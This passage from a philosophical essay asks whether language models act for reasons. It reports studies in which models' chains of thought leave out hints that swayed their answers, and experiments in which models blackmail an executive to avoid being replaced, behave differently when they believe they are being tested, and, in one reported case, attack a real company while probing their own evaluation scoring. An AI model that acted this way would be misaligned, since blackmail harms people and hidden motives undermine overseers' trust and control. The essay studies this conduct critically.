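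This doesn't answer Keshet's point about meaning. He can accept that a model has an elaborate internal organisation and still deny that its states mean anything to it. He also thinks a reasons-responsive model, which changes its output when the reasons change, is following statistical correlations rather than recognising the reasons as reasons.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) bases a similar conclusion on optimisation, arguing that norms can't govern a system if maximising an objective function fully determines how it moves from one state to the next. This argument is more plausible for an ideal utility maximiser than for a language model in use. Training adjusted the model's weights to improve its score, but the finished model doesn't calculate that score when it answers Nadia.

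In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) rely on embodied theories of mind, which connect agency to how living things maintain themselves. They argue that a language model is "a library-that-talks" and not an autonomous agent, because its own activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. Nothing happens to the model if it books the wrong train, but Nadia may not be able to pay her rent if she misses the interview. The model also doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and it meets only part of a third condition because it isn't the lasting source of its interactions with its surroundings.

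This is a good reason to doubt that a model has anything at stake, but a weaker argument that the model can't act on a reason. Nadia's travel agent might be retiring that afternoon and have nothing to gain from booking the right train, but he could still choose it for its arrival time. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that he learned to respond to reasons in a life in which things did matter to him.

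Another argument comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that giving a reason means taking on commitments. If Nadia says she is taking the train because it is the fastest, and someone shows her that the bus is faster, she has to withdraw her claim or defend it. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) applies this standard to one answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad pressed the model to use stronger moral language, then told it to assume an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic claims. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but it didn't clearly take responsibility for withdrawing what it had said.

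One answer from one model can't show much about language models in general, and people are often bad at withdrawing claims too. Also, Brandom's standard is about *giving* reasons. Nadia can run for a closing door for a reason without telling anyone what it is, so a model might fail this test and still have motivating reasons.

Chai and Railton make commitment look less demanding by comparing AI agents to companies. A company can pursue goals, follow or break rules, and answer for what it does, although it has no unified mind or moral feelings of its own. They suggest that society could hold AI agents to account in much the same way. Keshet could answer that a company's commitments mean something only because they mean something to the people in it.

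The two sides agree about much of how these systems work, but disagree about whether a state can be a belief, a desire or a reason just because of the part it plays in what a system does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think most leading theories say it can, and List's test relies on something similar. Keshet thinks the state must also mean something to the system itself. If he is right, we can't show that the assistant has a motivating reason just by finding out what its booking depended on.

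Millière and Buckner describe a similar disagreement about reasoning. Demanding accounts include a version of the taking condition. Other philosophers reject that condition because it would exclude animals and much of our own unconscious thought, and ask instead whether a system uses general procedures or only stored associations. A model that completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" may be using a stored association. If the assistant can compare any arrival time with any appointment, including ones it has never seen, it is probably using a more general procedure.

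I find the less demanding view more plausible for means-end reasoning, because we accept that children act for reasons without thinking about what a reason is. But on that view, whether the assistant chooses for good reasons depends on the details of what moves it to act, and we can't find those out just by asking it.

### Are the reasons a model writes down the ones that move it?

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, tested whether the chain of thought is a record of a model's reasons. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

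The models usually didn't mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left it out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger experiment of this kind on 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. It used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including appeals to agree with someone, information hidden in metadata, ways to exploit the grader and information that it would be unethical to use. The 41,832 runs were exactly enough for each model to answer every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint.

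Models varied widely in how often they acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. Seed-1.6-Flash did so 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9% of the time. The rate also depended on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% of those that appealed to agreement with someone.

So the low rates of 2025 don't hold for every model, but even the best model in Young's study failed to mention the hint roughly 10% of the time. We can't conclude that models became more honest between the two studies, because the studies tested different models and may have used different criteria for acknowledgement.

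The rates can also mislead because a model can change its answer by chance. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, 20 of them would have switched anyway, and the model mentions the hint as an influence in 40 of the chains of thought. The raw rate is 40%. If all 40 belong to the 80 answers that the hint changed, the model acknowledged the hint's influence in half of those cases. A researcher can estimate how many switches are due to chance by asking the same questions again without a hint.

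Following a hint isn't always a mistake either. A professor's opinion is some evidence about the right answer, so a model could follow it for a good reason. The problem is that someone who reads the chain of thought would think the model chose its answer for a different reason. It is as if Nadia took the train on her astrologer's advice but told everyone she chose it for its arrival time.

Hint experiments show that a chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the model's answer, but not whether the reasons it does contain had any effect. To test that, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic in 2023 cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it, then let the model continue from the edited version. On some tasks this often changed the final answer, and on others it hardly ever did. When the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning it had written.

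Some problems do require a model to reason in writing. Millière and Buckner explain that writing out intermediate steps lets a model solve problems with many dependent steps that it couldn't solve in a single pass through the network. If Nadia's assistant had to combine six connections and their delays, it could do some of the reasoning in the text it writes.

But a chain of thought can help a model in ways other than its meaning suggests. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the validity of the reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. Similarly, humming may help someone do sums without supplying any of the premises they reason from.

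So when the assistant writes that the 8:15 arrives at 9:20, we have some evidence about why it chose that train, but we should check that evidence. We could change the arrival time in the timetable it reads, and separately change the time it writes in its reasoning. If both changes affect the booking as they should, it is much more likely that the assistant used the arrival time as it described. If only the first change does, the assistant may have responded to the timetable without relying on its written reasoning.

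### Does a model respond to reasons against a means?

An assistant could adapt its plan to any timetable and still be willing to do something terrible to get Nadia a seat. *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments Anthropic ran in 2025, tested how models treat harmful means. The researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model had instructions to promote American industry, but it learned from the emails that the firm was changing direction and that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon. The emails also revealed that the executive was having an affair, and the model could try to stop him by threatening to expose it.

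Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the firm kept its old goals and had no plans to replace the model, the models didn't blackmail anyone. This comparison resembles the test of intention that guarantees an outcome and checks whether the action stops. The result suggests that the blackmail served to protect the model's goal or position, and that the models didn't simply blackmail people whenever they found a secret.

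Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead with it. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, they seem to have recognised a reason against the means without reacting to it. But a chain of thought may not show why a model acted, so the remark about ethics may have played no part in the choice.

The researchers also explicitly told the models not to do such things, which reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it. This is weaker evidence of sensitivity to moral reasons than it looks, because blackmail was just as bad for the executive before the instruction. A model that stopped only when told to was responding to the instruction.

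Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial. The scenarios left the models few other ways to achieve their goals and made the useful secret hard to miss, so a model might have treated the situation as a story in which someone was obviously supposed to use the secret. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. The researchers didn't control which runs fell into which group, so the difference doesn't show that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail.

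In a later study, *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Francesca Gomez tested ten models in a version of the blackmail scenario. Averaged across models and conditions, they blackmailed the executive in 38.73% of runs. The rate fell to 1.21% when they could instead report their concerns through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. This drop doesn't show that the models responded to what is wrong with blackmail, because the channel may have been a better means to the same end. We could test this by making the channel less effective and seeing whether the models went back to blackmail.

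Newer models have also done better on the original scenarios. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never behaved harmfully in them, but some harmful behaviour returned when researchers suppressed internal representations related to whether a situation was fake or suspicious. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

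These were all simulations, but in July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded the next month that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored. If METR is right, they used a harmful means to an end that hardly anyone would think worth the harm.

### Building a system that weighs reasons

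Some researchers want to represent reasons explicitly instead of hoping that training will make a system sensitive to them. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes adding a separate module to a reinforcement-learning agent. The module contains a list of normative reasons and an order of priority among them. It uses these to determine what the agent is obliged to do in its situation and blocks any action that doesn't conform, and the agent chooses from the remaining actions.

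Suppose Nadia's assistant had such a module and a stranger had booked the last seat on the 8:15. Nadia's need for a seat is a reason to cancel his booking, and his claim to the seat is a reason not to. If the second reason has priority, the module blocks the cancellation, and the assistant has to consider the bus. The proposal also includes a moral judge who gives feedback on particular cases. If the assistant found Nadia a lift by ringing her brother at four in the morning, the judge could point out that he was asleep, and the module would take this into account in future.

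*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) develops a related design, which also derives the reasons for each situation from a general theory of reasons and the system's current observations. One advantage is that the derivation is itself the justification. If the module blocks the cancellation because the seat belongs to someone else, that reason produced the decision and wasn't added afterwards. The designers also don't have to agree on one correct moral theory, since they can represent different views with different reasons and priorities.

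But a module that blocks bad actions doesn't make the rest of the system respond to the reasons against them. The learned part of the assistant might still rate cancelling the booking as the best option and take the bus only because the module blocks the cancellation. Its position is like Nadia's when her brother reads the timetable and tells her which trains are lucky. The agent responds to the stranger's claim on his seat if we count the module and the learned part as one agent, but not if we count only the learned part.

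The module also has to recognise when its reasons apply. A rule against taking other people's seats is no use if the assistant doesn't recognise that a seat is taken, or that a "temporary hold" in the booking system is someone's reservation. Chai and Railton argue that applying ethical principles takes skills that nobody can fully write down as rules and that people acquire through practice. They compare what AI agents need to a child's upbringing, in which the child learns what harms others together with how to understand situations and predict what will happen. On that view, a system needs to learn to notice reasons as well as to rank them. Chai and Railton say that researchers have only begun to find out what kind of training would teach this.
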